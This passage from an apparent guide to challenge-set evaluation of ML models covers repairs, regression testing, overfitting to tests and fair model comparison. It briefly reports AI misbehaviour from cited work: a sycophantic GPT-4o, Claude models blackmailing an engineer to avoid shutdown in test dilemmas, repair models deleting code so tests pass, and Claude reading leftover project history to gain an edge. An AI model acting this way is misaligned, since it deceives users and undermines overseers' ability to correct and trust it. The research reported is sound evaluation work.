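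The practitioners Robertson and colleagues interviewed at Apple used different criteria to decide which failures to fix first. Some gave priority to failures that affect many users or happen often, while one manager wanted to help the users with the worst experience, even if they were few. Companies may also consider who the users are. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, quotes an engineer who worked on a system that allocates computing resources to customers. At the start of the Covid pandemic, the company wrote fixed rules to reserve resources for hospitals, and it sometimes rejected changes that would have improved the overall figures.

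Some failures are too serious to trade against others. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar suggest reporting one pass rate for checks that should block a release and another for problems the team can tolerate. They discourage complicated weighted scores, because nobody can tell what improved for users when a score rises from 3.2 to 3.7. The table above is safer for choosing the next repair than for measuring progress.

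### How translation staff chose

Robertson and colleagues watched seven people at Apple make choices of this kind with Angler. Three were engineers and four had roles such as product management, design or analytics. In sessions of 45 minutes to an hour, they explored real data from their own English–Spanish model and did three tasks:

1. Examine the set of translations whose numbers didn't match the source.
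2. Choose a set about an unfamiliar topic and explore it.
3. Divide a hypothetical budget of 2,000 sentences among the sets. Professional translators would grade or correct the chosen sentences.

All seven participants knew some Spanish, but not enough to check most of the translations, so they looked for sets with low ChrF scores, low familiarity scores and many more user requests than training sentences. Five began by sorting the table of sets by one or more of these measures, and four of those five also preferred larger sets. Three participants took into account that an average over a few sentences is unreliable.

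All the participants looked beyond the numbers. One read the sentences, found a lot of spam, pornography and automated messages, and decided not to rely on the scores alone. An engineer recalled that sentences whose keywords suggested news articles had turned out to be fraudulent messages.

After reading, participants disagreed about what was worth improving. One wanted to prioritize uses that matched the company's values, such as helping small businesses, over sexually explicit content. Another saw no reason to treat explicit content differently if people were translating it.

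Participants also asked whether a failure needed translators at all. Changed numbers can be urgent to repair, but a unit test can find them, and one engineer proposed fixing them by generating variations on existing training sentences, such as "I ate breakfast on Monday" from "I ate breakfast on Sunday". Participants preferred to spend the budget and the translators' time on more complex problems, such as specialised vocabulary.

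Most participants declined to divide the 2,000 sentences, even hypothetically. They had too little time to examine the long list of sets, and many wanted more information or a way to pick out smaller groups within a set. Robertson and colleagues therefore report how participants reasoned, but not how they would have divided the sentences.

The study did not test whether the sets people favoured contained more translation errors than the others, or whether Angler led to better choices than another tool would have. A team could check its own choices by drawing its first 500 sentences at random, 50 from each of nine sets and 50 from ordinary traffic. If the favoured sets were no worse than ordinary traffic, the team would still have 1,500 sentences to use elsewhere.

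### Kinds of repair

The usual repair at Apple was to add training data of the kind the model handled badly and retrain it. For one data scientist, the answer was "pretty much always" more representative data. But the practitioners whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed also described repairs that leave the model as it is. The examples here are invented:

| Repair | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
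| More training data | The model has seen too few inputs of this kind, and the team can retrain it | Add sentences with numbers of many sizes and formats |
| Block list | A few outputs are never acceptable | Stop the model from adding a swear word |
| Lookup table | Users often send the same input, and it has one right answer | Store the correct translation of a standard safety warning |
| Changed classes | A classifier's categories don't fit what users send | Add "none of these" to an app that sorts photos |
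| Changed interface | The failure depends on how the input reaches the model | Ask the user to retake a dark photo |
| Extra processing of the input | A program can remove the trigger without changing the meaning | Delete thousands commas before translation |

When a failure affects many people or is particularly offensive, practitioners may make a quick repair first and a slower, more thorough one later. OpenAI did this in 2025, when a new version of GPT-4o was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI withdrew that version and changed the standing instructions of the model that remained in use. Such instructions are easy to change but affect a model less than further training does, so OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with a score that penalised sycophancy.

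Filters can also be more effective than retraining. An engineer in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* worked on a customer-support chatbot that might say a business opened at 9 am without knowing its hours. The team withheld any suggested reply that contained a time. Other engineers kept an old or simple model ready to take over when the main one broke.

A filter that runs before users see the output needs to be more precise than a test that only collects cases for someone to read. The invented team's unit test flags 2,000 translations a month, of which about 800 are wrong. As a filter, it would block 1,200 acceptable translations along with the 800 wrong ones. The team could instead show the original number beside each flagged translation and let the user compare the two.

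### Checking that the repair works

Suppose the team chooses the easiest repair for its number error, which is to delete every thousands comma before translation. Its matched cases suggest this will work, but the team worked out the repair from those 40 failed sentences, so it needs different sentences to test it. It should set aside part of the challenge set before starting work, and use the same search to collect new sentences from a later month's log.

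Two hundred new sentences may be enough to check a repair if both versions of the system translate all of them. If the old version fails on 5% of sentences, the repaired version fails on 1%, and the repair causes no new failures, there is about an 80% chance that at least six sentences will fail only in the old version. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03 for a six-to-none split. Testing both versions on the same new sentences also avoids crediting the repair for failures that would have disappeared on a rerun anyway.

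The repair may also cause errors on requests outside the challenge set. The team's search for large numbers also matched lists typed without spaces, such as "rooms 2,114 and 115", which appear in about 400 requests a month. Deleting the comma would turn rooms 2 and 114 into room 2114. The repair could therefore create about as many errors as it prevents, and the challenge set would not reveal this because the team left these lists out of it. A narrower rule, such as deleting the comma only next to a currency, would leave these lists unchanged but miss some of the original errors.

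A small sample of ordinary requests can easily miss rare damage. If the team checks 300 random requests and finds no new errors, the repair could still be spoiling up to about 1% of translations, or 10,000 a month, while preventing 400 errors. To rule out new errors as frequent as the old ones, the team would have to check about 7,500 random requests and find no damage. It can avoid most of this work by running the whole log through the system before and after the repair and reading only the translations that differ. Deleting commas can affect only the 12,000 requests that match the search, whereas retraining the model could change any of the million.

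OpenAI checked its work on sycophancy using both a fixed set of conversations and live traffic. On the fixed set, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, a drop of 64%. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users. The live result matters more because OpenAI had used sycophancy scores to train the model on conversations that resembled real traffic, as those in the fixed set did.

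Companies with many customers often release a change in stages, starting with a small share of traffic. Some engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* first used a "shadow" stage, in which the new model processes live requests but users see only the old model's answers. This would suit a translation service well, but it works less well for a recommendation system, because its developers need to know how people respond to the suggestions.

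### Overfitting to the set

A model trained on a challenge set may learn to pass it without learning much else. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) studied this in *Checking HATECHECK*, using HateCheck, a set of 3,728 cases for testing hate-speech detectors. The cases cover 29 kinds of expression, grouped into 11 classes. The negation class, for example, includes both hateful sentences and harmless ones such as "No [group] deserves to die".

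The researchers trained BERT models on HateCheck, leaving out one kind of case at a time, and accuracy on the missing kind improved. When they left out a whole class, accuracy on that class did not improve, and the models became worse at classifying ordinary tweets. By analogy, training the invented translation model on dollar amounts might help it with euros but not with dates.

In a larger study, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, used the CheckList tests for three tasks. The results for reading comprehension, in which a model picks the answer to a question out of a passage, show how misleading a simple retest can be. The last three columns give the harmonic mean of the ordinary score and the pass rate on the tests, which is low if either of the two is low:

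| Training | Ordinary questions answered exactly | Kinds of test seen in training | Kinds left out | Classes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 84.6% | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary data, then tests | 3.8% | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Ordinary data, then a mixture of both | 83.4% | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

Training on the tests alone nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer ordinary questions. Some models answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. They passed the invariance tests because their answers never changed. Mixing in ordinary data prevented most of the damage.

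Even with the mixture, the score rose by less than one point on kinds of test the model had not trained on, compared with 22 points on the kinds it had. The test cases in the "seen" column were new to the model, so the researchers had to hold out whole kinds of test, not just individual cases, to expose the problem. On sentiment analysis, the same mixture also improved the scores for unseen kinds and classes, so the result depends on the task.

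Training on one kind of example can also make a model worse at a similar-looking kind. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" doesn't mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?". A model trained on only one of these patterns tends to give the same answer for the other.

A similar problem has appeared in models much larger and newer than BERT. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to fix a failure in Claude models, which sometimes took seriously unethical actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers generated scenarios like those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the wrongdoing. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also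 explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on test-like scenarios improved results on the original test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A dataset in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas matched that improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did best in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as weakness to one trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The invented number error is probably narrow enough to train on directly, but a general carelessness with facts would not be.

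A fix can overfit to the tests even if no one trains the model on them. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) examined language models that repair faulty programs. In about 24% of the failures it analysed, the repaired program passed every test supplied but was still wrong. In one case, a model deleted a block of code that should have run when a file existed, and no test covered that case. A person who keeps rewriting a prompt until every case passes can make the same kind of mistake.

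### Keeping old failures from returning

Once a failure has been fixed, the challenge set can become a regression test, which checks that a later change has not broken something that used to work. Anthropic distinguishes regression tests from capability tests, which contain tasks the system still struggles with. A capability test should start with a low pass rate, leaving room to improve, while the pass rate on a regression test should stay close to 100%. When the system does well on a capability test, the team can start using that test as a regression test.

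Ten of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described adding live failures to their test data. At one company, every failed prediction went into a queue, which three people met weekly to review. Analysts then collected more data like the failures. Another engineer grouped cases by the model's errors and built a separate test set for each group the model handled badly.

Any change to the system can bring an old failure back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of important tasks and past failures and running it automatically after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the document ranking, and after major updates to the documents themselves. The new outputs may be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not contain new factual errors or leak more private details.

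Newer models can be worse than older ones at some tasks. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared models that write Python code and found that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. When OpenAI released GPT-5, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two kinds of forbidden content, threatening hate and sexual exploitation. Researchers who read the sexual exploitation outputs judged the violations low in severity, but OpenAI still promised improvements in both categories.

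A single failed case is weak evidence of a regression, because a language model's output is partly random. If each of 100 sentences has a 99% chance of passing on any run, all 100 will pass only 37% of the time, so a team that treated every failure as a regression would raise a false alarm on most runs. An overall score, on the other hand, can hide a real regression. A new model could raise the pass rate on 500 sentences from 90% to 92% even as its passes on the 40 sentences with dates fall from 38 to 30.

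*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of similar cases, each of which the old version mostly passed or mostly failed. After a change, the program runs a few cases from each group, looks for signs of trouble in how the system worked, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. In tests on AI agents that repair software, checking groups in this order found the affected ones sooner than checking them in random order. Random order is an easy standard to beat, but the method could save money when each case takes an agent many steps.

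The expected answers in a regression test must come from someone who knows what is right. Saving the current model's outputs and requiring future models to match them preserves any errors they contain. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured a version of this problem in ordinary software. When language models wrote tests for faulty changes to a program, the tests treated 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults as correct behaviour. A developer who later repaired such a fault would see a test fail and have to work out whether the code or the test was wrong.

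### When a set gets old

Challenge sets become less useful as models improve. Models had come to pass almost every case in the older test that OpenAI's Production Benchmarks replaced, and OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that it would soon stop publishing the older test. Differences on a saturated test like this can easily be noise, and OpenAI judged that they were noise in the personal data category.

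Before retiring a saturated test, a team should consider what it costs to run and how much harm a missed failure would do. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar say they would run an expensive model-graded test every couple of weeks, or drop it, if every case passes and the failure would do only moderate harm. A cheap rule can run on every change even if nothing ever fails it. They would keep an expensive test for whether a legal assistant leaks confidential information and run it before each release, because one leak could be so damaging. They would also try to make that test harder.

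A set can also be too easy to show progress. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first. According to Anthropic, Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Low scores need checking too. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After corrections, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score rose to 95%.

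Usage changes as well. If the invented service gains many customers who translate tenancy agreements, a set built from price lists will represent its traffic less and less well. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends reading at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks and after any major change, incident or surge in complaints, plus 10 to 20 unusual traces a week between these reviews. Mature systems may need a full review only once a month. These figures come from experience, and a service with few requests or very serious errors might choose others.

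A challenge set that keeps changing needs a maintainer. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, one engineer complained that everyone working on a model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation code, so they disagreed about whether the model was ready for release. At Anthropic, dedicated teams maintain the shared testing software, while subject experts and product teams write most of the tasks.

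The third way a set loses value is leakage, which happens when the model gets access to the test cases or their answers. Developers train models on text from the web, so a published test can end up in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues ruled this out by using models whose initial training had ended before the blackmail test became public. Leaks can also occur during testing. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the project history left from earlier attempts.

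The invented team could accidentally leak even its private challenge set into its training data. If it corrects the set's translations and trains on them, the next model may reproduce them from memory and still change numbers in other sentences. The team's written claim, search pattern and pass criterion don't leak in the same way, so the team can use them to draw 200 new sentences from the latest log and grade them whenever it stops trusting the old ones.

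## What a result shows about the quality of a model

Suppose the invented translation team repairs its number error, draws 200 new sentences from the log and finds no wrong numbers. By the time this result reaches a customer, it may have turned into "the model is good with numbers", which is a much larger claim. People rest six kinds of claim on a challenge set, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

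| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The failure exists | One wrong output that a careful reader confirms, with its input and the model version |
| It is systematic | A failure rate clearly above the team's limit, on cases chosen without looking at the outputs |
| This model has it more than that one | Both models' results on the same cases, which nobody picked because one of the models had failed them |
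| It is fixed | Results for the old and new versions on fresh cases, and a check for new errors elsewhere |
| It is absent | More than any finite test can supply, though a test can put a ceiling on the failure rate for a defined kind of input |
| The model is good or bad overall | A representative sample of the model's work, with severity taken into account |

One example is enough to show that a failure exists. If the log contains *250 dólares* for "1,250 dollars", the model made that error, even if it never makes it again. A single example does not establish any of the other claims, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. Twelve failures in 40 sentences can show that an error is systematic without showing whether a rival model makes it just as often.

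### Why passing shows less than failing

Gardner and colleagues, who proposed contrast sets, argue that these sets can reveal that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can never confirm that it is correct, because nobody can write out every input close to a given case. They add that ordinary test sets and challenge sets have the same limit.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) say that a good score on one of the 29 tests of hate-speech detectors in *HateCheck* shows that the model lacks one particular weakness, not that it has a general strength. Even this may be too strong a conclusion, because most of the cases come from templates that name each of seven groups in turn. The 133 cases of negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die", therefore probably amount to 19 different sentences. If a model passed all 133, the upper end of the 95% interval for its failure rate would be 2.8%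 if the cases were counted separately, but 17% if the seven versions of each sentence were counted as one case.

A model can also pass a test for a bad reason. Röttger and colleagues tried SiftNinja, a commercial filter, in January 2021. It labelled nearly everything as harmless, so it got every case right on five of the 11 tests of harmless text but recognised only 9% of the hateful cases. Its perfect scores can't be interpreted without the results on the contrasting hateful cases.

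Failing is stronger evidence, provided that the test isn't at fault. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people find easy and language models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families, each with an original and several variants that change names, order or layout. After dropping questions that too few people could solve, they audited the remaining 251 families and threw out 115, for reasons that included ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, trouble with the automatic grader and variants that changed the task. Without that audit, they might have blamed the models for many faults in the questions.

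### What a long run of passes can support

Enough passes can put an upper limit on how often a model fails in a defined group of inputs, but no number of passes rules out a failure on the next input. With no failures in 200 randomly drawn sentences, the 95% interval for the model's failure rate ends at about 1.9%. If the log holds 8,000 such requests a month, a 1.9% failure rate would mean about 150 errors a month. The limit assumes that the grader catches every error. If the grader misses half of them, the limit rises to almost 4%.

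A challenge set's cases must vary in the ways that users' requests do, because a model can handle several versions of a task and fail another. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each of 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four. The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of individual runs, but their average chance of answering all four prompts in a family correctly, four times each, was only 80.5% to 92.4%.

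Part of that drop is arithmetic, since 16 successes in a row are less likely than one. The distribution of the failures is more informative. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt had 78 failures in 108 runs, compared with 11 in 324 runs for the other three combined. Anyone who had tested only those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

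Smaller models can be even more sensitive to rewording. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on natural rewordings of benchmark questions. The expected deviation in performance on a new question was 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

The team would learn little about dates or fractions from two hundred passes on sentences about deposits. A random sample from the log reflects the variety in users' requests that month, so it supports a limited claim: "In last month's sentences with a number written like 1,250, this version changed the number less than 2% of the time." It does not support the broader claim that the model no longer changes numbers.

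### Comparing models on one model's failures

A test set built from one model's failures is more unfair to that model when other models share fewer of those failures. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five language models 500 calculation problems. Across pairs of models, the correlation in which problems they got right ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. Suppose models A and B each get 80% of problems right, with a correlation in that range. On a set of all the problems A got wrong, A scores zero and B scores between 28% and 50%, although the two are equally good.

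A challenge set built from model A's failures also puts models related to A at a disadvantage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors if they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Accurate models also share more errors with each other, so a set built from one strong model's failures may be hard for other strong models too.

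#### Experiments with filtered test sets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 models of the BERT generation and four language datasets. They used each model in turn as a filter:

1. They partly trained the filtering model on the task and used it to compute an embedding of each example.
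2. They trained many simple classifiers on those embeddings, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. They removed the test examples that most of the classifiers got right.
4. They repeated the last two steps until few examples were left to remove.

They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on each filtered set. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, most of the models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. When the filter and the tested model shared a pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose.

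Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because models that all score between 35% and 45% can easily swap places. The filters also disproportionately selected examples whose labels people had disagreed about, and stronger filters did so more. A low score on such a set may therefore partly reflect disputed labels.

Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa, the target of the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about this method because they had so few hand-collected sets to examine.

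Newer benchmarks often use a panel of models as the filter, which spreads the unfairness across several models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* shows why a model's own result in the filter can never help it. Suppose a panel of four keeps the tasks that fewer than half its members solve, and exactly one of the other three has solved a task. The panel then drops the task if the fourth model also solves it, and keeps it otherwise. When the fourth model's result decides whether a task stays, it can therefore only remove tasks that the model solved or keep tasks that it failed.

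The study measured this penalty using stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. A member lost 4.07 percentage points through its own vote on a panel of eight models and 0.39 points on a panel of 96. Scoring the members on outputs from a second prompt format, which had not been used in the vote, reduced the loss on an eight-model panel to 1.24 points. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family of models, other models in that family lost about 0.66 points even though they had not voted.

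The effect is harder to isolate in a published benchmark. MMLU-Pro removed the original MMLU questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Relative to their scores on the full set, five of those eight models did 1.68 points worse on average on the remaining MMLU questions than comparable models that were not used in the filtering. The difference ranged from 5.36 points worse for Llama-2-13b to 1.06 points better for Yi-6B. A later review also removed questions, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

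These penalties are small because each model had only one vote among several. When a challenge set is built from a single model's failures, the selection depends on that model alone, so it scores zero on the run used to select the cases.

#### Making the comparison fairer

Some well-known tests were designed to be difficult for particular models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) made each task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) collected questions adversarially against GPT-4's answers. If another model outscores those Gemini models on the first test, or GPT-4 on the second, that is weaker evidence of a better model than the same lead on a test built without any of them.

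In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if it had been failed by at least one of seven models, three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. OpenAI's models then took three of the top four places. They may be better, but questions that Google's and Anthropic's models fail had more chances of being included. On single tries, the best OpenAI model led the best Google model by only one percentage point, 97.8% to 96.8%, so even a small bias could affect that comparison.

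The safest way to compare models is to choose cases by their inputs. Gardner and colleagues advise writers not to look at any model's outputs while altering cases, though they accept a few trials beforehand to find out which phenomena deserve attention. A team that wants a set of only failures can run both models on the same random sentences and keep every sentence that at least one model gets wrong. This discards only sentences that both models got right, so the difference in their failure counts stays the same.

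A set can still mislead if its mix of easy and hard cases differs from what users send, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues. In an invented example, model A mistranslates 1% of ordinary sentences and 30% of those with large numbers, while model B mistranslates 3% and 20%. On a set where half the sentences contain large numbers, B does better, with 11.5% wrong against A's 15.5%. If only 5% of real requests contain large numbers, A does better, with 2.45% wrong against B's 3.85%. Both results are correct, but only the second shows which model would make fewer errors for users.

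### Overstated failures and hidden ones

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warns that researchers often make models sound worse than they are. For example, a 2017 test added misleading text to reading-comprehension questions, and the best system studied at the time scored 39 out of 100. A 2019 model scored 69, which halved the error rate, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in current systems. Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018.

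A more basic criticism of sets built from failures is that any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a set of its own mistakes, however good it is. A careful person could also score zero on a set of their own answers that were marked wrong, because people disagree about some answers and the majority's view becomes the official one. Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

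Overstating failures does practical harm. A company that finds a system useful has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. People who underrate today's models will also prepare badly for stronger ones. Results now go out of date quickly. On Humanity's First Exam, the chance of getting a whole family right four times in a row was 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.7% for its successor, Fable 5.2.

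Averages can hide serious failures, as HateCheck showed with models from 2020 and early 2021. Perspective, Google's commercial system, correctly classified 76.6% of all the cases but only 15.6% of the posts that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. A website that deleted everything Perspective flagged would therefore have removed many posts objecting to hate. A BERT model got 69% to 74% of the template cases right for each of six other groups, but only 35% for women. Bowman would not dismiss such findings, and considers hype no less real or harmful than underclaiming.

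Kelly and colleagues chose questions for Humanity's First Exam partly for "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. Yet 12 of the 18 models got more than 91% of single tries right, while people working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. The selection favoured the people, since the researchers kept questions that at least three out of four people had solved and at least one model had failed. Someone who saw only the failures might therefore wrongly conclude that these models can't count. But the errors are real, and they could break an automated process that depends on many correct answers in a row.

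A failure rate and an average measure different things, so a team should report both and not use either to dismiss the other. The invented model might translate 99% of requests acceptably and still be unsafe for invoices. Bowman proposes that reports of failures state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

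### Whether a test deserves its label

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because one main reviewer coded most papers and agreement was moderate on the 46 that the team reviewed twice.

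Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, most of which apply directly to a challenge set. The builder should define the phenomenon being tested, keep other difficulties from affecting the score, and draw cases that represent the whole task. The builder should also state the limits of any reused data, check whether the model has already seen the cases, report uncertainty, study the errors, and explain why the test supports the claim.

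Their example of an unrepresentative test applies well to the invented team. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. They also judge GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, to be generally valid as a test of school maths, but ask for more clarity when people treat a score as evidence of "logical reasoning". The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the benchmark does not separate these skills.

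The original claim of a challenge set is easier to justify because it is narrow. To claim that a model keeps the value of numbers written like 1,250 when translating from English to Spanish, a team needs little more than suitable sentences and a sound grader. If the team later renames the set "numerical accuracy", the set also needs to include dates, fractions, units and numbers in words, and a set called "translation quality" needs to include nearly everything that users translate.

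Judging a model's overall quality therefore requires a broader sample. Röttger and colleagues recommend HateCheck as a supplement to held-out sets of real hate speech. OpenAI's simulations of ordinary traffic predicted changes in its models' behaviour better than its hard prompts did. A poor result on a challenge set can still be reason enough to block a release.

### A template for reporting a result

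This template includes Bowman's three questions and asks which models influenced the choice of cases, as *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* recommends. The last column reports the invented comparison between large and small sums of money:

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The inputs, the failure and the comparison, in one sentence | The model changes numbers more often in sentences with large sums of money than in sentences with small ones |
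| Source of cases | Log, complaints, templates or a language model, with dates | One month's usage log, without customers whose contracts forbid reading their text |
| Selection rule | How the team drew the cases, and whether any model's failures influenced the choice | 40 random sentences for each size of sum, drawn with translations hidden, and only one from each group of near-copies |
| Model versions | Version, settings and runs per case, and whether a much better model is available | The version in use that month, at normal settings, with one run per sentence; no other model tested |
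| Grader | Who or what decided, by which criterion, and how often the grader errs | One reader of Spanish, using the written pass criterion; no second reader, so error rate unknown |
| Counts | Failures and totals for each group, and any cases left out | 12 of 40 with large sums and 3 of 40 with small sums; none left out |
| Interval | The uncertainty of each rate, the test of the difference and the number of suspicions tested | 18% to 45% and 3% to 20%; p = 0.02, with only this suspicion tested |
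| Claims not supported | Stronger conclusions that a reader might draw by mistake | That the comma causes the errors; that 30% of all requests fail; that another model would do better; that the model translates badly overall |
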